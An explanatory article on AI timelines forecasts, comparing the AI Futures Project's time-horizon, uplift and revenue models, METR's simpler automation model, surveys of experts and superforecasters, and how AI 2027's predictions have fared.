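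With Lifland's central settings, the December model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the old time-horizon model did. The forecast is later mainly because AI speeds up research less in the new model. If the old model is run with exponential growth instead, it gives September 2028, and the difference shrinks to 3.25 years. Only about 0.6 years of the difference came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than Lifland had expected.

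Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was mid-2032. In April 2025, Lifland's adjusted forecast had also been later than the model's, at 2030 instead of December 2028, and he thought events since then had supported the later date.

The new model's forecasts were still very sensitive to the shape of the time-horizon trend. When Kokotajlo switched his version to exponential growth and changed nothing else, the forecast for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. Exponential growth with the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, gave a forecast of 2030. Kokotajlo wanted to replace time horizons with regular measurements of coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI, but there were too few at the time.

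### METR's simpler model

In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, an alternative to the AI Futures Model with eight adjustable numbers instead of 33. Kwa criticised the larger model for depending so heavily on time horizons. Changing only how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets could move that model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

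Kwa's model leaves time horizons out. It follows f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and assumes that people work only on the rest. Human labour then goes 1 / (1 − f) times as far, which is twice as far at 50% automation and 100 times as far at 99%. The share rises along an S-shaped curve:

f / (1 − f) = (E / E₅₀)^v

E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly better AI leads to more automation.

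At the middle of Kwa's ranges, f was 37.5% in January 2026 and v is about 0.35. The left side of the equation was then 0.6, and at 99% automation it is 99, or 165 times as high. Reaching that level requires effective compute to grow about two-million-fold. In Kwa's model, effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year (5-fold from software and 2.6-fold from hardware). At that rate, it would take 5.7 years, until late 2031. The full simulation also includes slower hardware growth after 2029 and faster software progress from automation, and its median is 2032.

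Most of Kwa's assumptions push the date later: AI never automates all of the work, time horizons never grow faster than exponentially, and research taste brings no extra acceleration. The model still reaches 99% automation in 2032, which is some evidence that early dates don't depend entirely on the shape of the time-horizon curve.

Kwa built the model in about 15 hours and calls its inputs educated guesses. He also doubts that anyone could test it on earlier years, because AI automated so little research before 2025. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone slows it. Another forecaster thought the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040.

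Kwa's date also isn't directly comparable with the others, because it is for automating 99% of AI research, with people still doing some tasks, while the others are for automating all of coding alone.

### Earlier dates in April 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland's published forecast in December 2025 had been mid-2032.

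New evidence caused most of the change this time. Growth was faster on METR's revised tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 and other new models continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered this to one year. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had meanwhile reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

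A reader asked why the two forecasters were still so far apart. Lifland answered in the discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog by changing Kokotajlo's settings to his own, one at a time:

| Kokotajlo's model with | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| His own settings | June 2028 |
| Lifland's doubling time, 4.5 months instead of 4 | October 2028 |
| Lifland's required horizon as well, 125 years instead of 1 | December 2029 |
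| All of Lifland's settings | November 2029 |

Most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from the time horizon each requires of an automated coder. Kokotajlo thinks the coder can be less reliable, and the two forecasters count time differently for tasks that many people do in parallel. At a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, going from a one-year horizon to a 125-year horizon would take 31 months. In the model it takes only 14, because horizons grow faster than exponentially and AI is already speeding up research by then. A 125-fold difference in the required horizon therefore changes the forecast date by little more than a year, but only if horizons grow as the model assumes.

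### Extrapolating coding uplift

By August 2026 the group had found a way to use coding uplift. It extrapolates the gain from AI, which is the uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. If the gain grows exponentially, the wait for an automated coder is

doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The gain (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. These estimates put the arrival of the automated coder in May 2028, counting from mid-August 2026.

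Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter:

| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Doublings | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

An uplift of 1.2, which is close to METR's higher result in its second trial, and an uplift of 4, which Anthropic's staff reported, give dates 20 months apart. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the figure in the group's full model, has less effect, adding less than four months. This low sensitivity to the requirement is the method's main advantage over time horizons, where plausible requirements range from weeks to centuries.

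The doubling time is hard to establish. Anthropic's surveys put uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4, so the gain grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3. That implies a doubling time of about two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because of Lifland's and Greenblatt's sense that growth is slower.

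The group argues that exaggeration by Anthropic's staff would not change the trend much unless it grew between the surveys. But the trend is calculated from the uplift minus 1, which makes it sensitive even to a constant error. If staff overstated their speed by 20% both times, the true uplifts were about 1.04 and 3.3, and the gain grew 56-fold instead of 12-fold. The early survey also covered only heavy users of Claude Code.

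In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI takes over the remaining coding tasks, so the forecast date is earlier than in the simple calculation. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quoted Kokotajlo's median from this method as October 2027, with an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031.

Other readers questioned whether uplift measures the right thing. A company could become 20 times as fast at coding and still produce nothing without a few engineers to do the work AI cannot. The group replied that AI is taking over coding gradually, so rising uplift shows how close it is to doing everything. This is plausible if the remaining tasks get steadily easier for AI. Brendan Halstead, who joined Lifland and Kokotajlo in publishing forecasts in August, suggested that the argument could fail if AI's technical skill improves faster than its honesty and judgement. People would then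 have to keep checking its work, and the growth in uplift might slow.

### Revenue, and why the methods agree

The group's third method is based on revenue. So far, the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it reached an automated coder, then use this trend to estimate the matching capability level and when it would be reached. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on competition, profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to customers. The group expects Anthropic's tenfold yearly growth to slow, and assumes a current rate of fivefold to sevenfold.

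All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. He said he had guessed the inputs before calculating the results. But the same people chose the inputs for each method, and the group admits that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his own uplift settings. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be.

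Overall, the August update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these probabilities were overconfident and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

The group also clarified that its dates assume AI develops as fast as technically possible. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for political delays, but some of the forecasters had left these out. If governments slow AI down, a later date would not show that the technical forecast was wrong.

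### Surveys of forecasters and experts

Surveys show that other people's views differ greatly from these, although the answers depend heavily on the question. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, but 2116 for machines that could do every job. Their answers also changed a lot depending on whether they were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year it would reach a given probability. The AI Futures Project takes this difference between the two formats as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about the subject.

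A 2025 pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast. The study defined this as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well in forecasting competitions.

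| Median probability of a threefold acceleration | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no further information | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The superforecasters' estimate more than doubled when they imagined AI succeeding at month-long research projects, while the experts' hardly changed, which nearly closed the gap between the groups. Imagining a high score on RE-Bench's day-long tasks made little difference to either group, partly because many participants already expected one by 2027. Both groups thought a rapid acceleration was more likely in improvements made after a model's main training than in the supply of computing power.

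The groups disagreed more when asked to imagine that a panel of experts had agreed AI could replace human researchers. The AI experts then thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained sceptical. The groups disagreed most about the consequences. The superforecasters' median probabilities were all below 0.5% for events such as a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 or a halving of world energy use within a year, while the AI experts' were all above 18%.

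The study had so few participants that one or two people could move a median a lot, and answers to several questions differed by factors of thousands or more. The experts were also not a representative sample of the field. The study is more useful for learning what evidence would change people's minds than for its probabilities. AI has since become much better at long engineering tasks, but agents have not yet met the study's condition of beating researchers on open-ended projects.

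LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports on a panel that regularly answers questions about AI. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, both the experts and the superforecasters on the panel came to expect AI to have a larger impact by 2040.

Kokotajlo's dates are still earlier than those on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog reported that his August median for AI at the level of top experts was November 2028. In early September, the Metaculus median for artificial general intelligence was February 2033. The two questions define their milestones differently, but the difference is probably too small to explain a gap of more than four years.

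### How AI 2027's predictions have fared

The AI Futures Project also compares its own scenario with events. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on measurable predictions ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace up to the end of 2025.

The group then adjusts the scenario's dates for the slower pace. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and places the automated coder at the start of 2027, which the group counts as 21 months later. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the same progress takes 28 months, which moves the automated coder to August 2027. At 65%, it takes 32 months, which gives December 2027. Both dates assume a constant pace. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the start of the rapid acceleration from late 2027 to mid-2028.

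The 65% figure depends on how the group averaged 15 predictions, seven of which were about computing power. The group first averaged within each category, so that computing power would not dominate, and got 58% to 66% depending on the method. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Some of the clearest results were these:

| Subject | *AI 2027* | What happened |
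|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenBrain's lead over its rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months between the top American companies |

Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Participants in an AI Digest survey, analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Benchmark scores and commercial success therefore can't be used interchangeably to measure how fast AI is progressing.

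How well the time horizon forecast has held up depends on which version of it is used. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation where the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the mistaken graph that titotal had criticised.

The prediction about AI's effect on research also scored badly, mainly because its starting estimate was too high. The AI Futures Project had written the scenario before METR's first trial found that AI slowed developers down. It later lowered its estimate for early 2025 so much that its new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its old one for the start. In the comments, it suggested that this made the grade arguably too harsh. The scenario has AI making software progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's figures for Anthropic in October imply roughly 2.6, with wide uncertainty,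 so this prediction may prove too low.

In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase reflects a change in which predictions the group graded rather than faster progress. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the large miss on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on schedule.

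The largest error in August was about public attention, since answers to the survey question the group had chosen showed no increase in how much people cared about AI. The scenario also had China's government merging the leading AI projects into one in mid-2026, which had not happened. Its forecast that Chinese models would be six months behind was about right, as the gap was about seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

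Forecasters who grade their own predictions can be generous, especially when a prediction has no number. The group judged most of its predictions of this kind to be on schedule. One reader pointed out that these included descriptions of Agent-1, although no real model had the time horizon that the group's own graph gave Agent-1. Another objected that "frequently updated" could mean almost anything. The group also counted bioweapon capabilities as on track because Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards, but a reader noted that Anthropic had done so as a precaution, because it could not rule out the danger.

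Still, the group graded its scenario more strictly than an outside review did. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* put progress only about one month behind the scenario. At the group's estimate of 65% of the scenario's pace, progress would have been about two months behind after six months.

A more serious limitation is that the predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends, so their success is little evidence for the rapid acceleration the scenario describes for 2027. Kokotajlo also gives the grade as one reason for an early date, so a generous grade would make his forecast earlier.

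Some of *AI 2027*'s predictions for the end of 2026 will be harder to meet. A typical simulation from the April 2025 model reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by then. In the newer model, a path that keeps up with the scenario needs a horizon of about a year. In November, METR found that the best models could complete tasks that take people about one working week.
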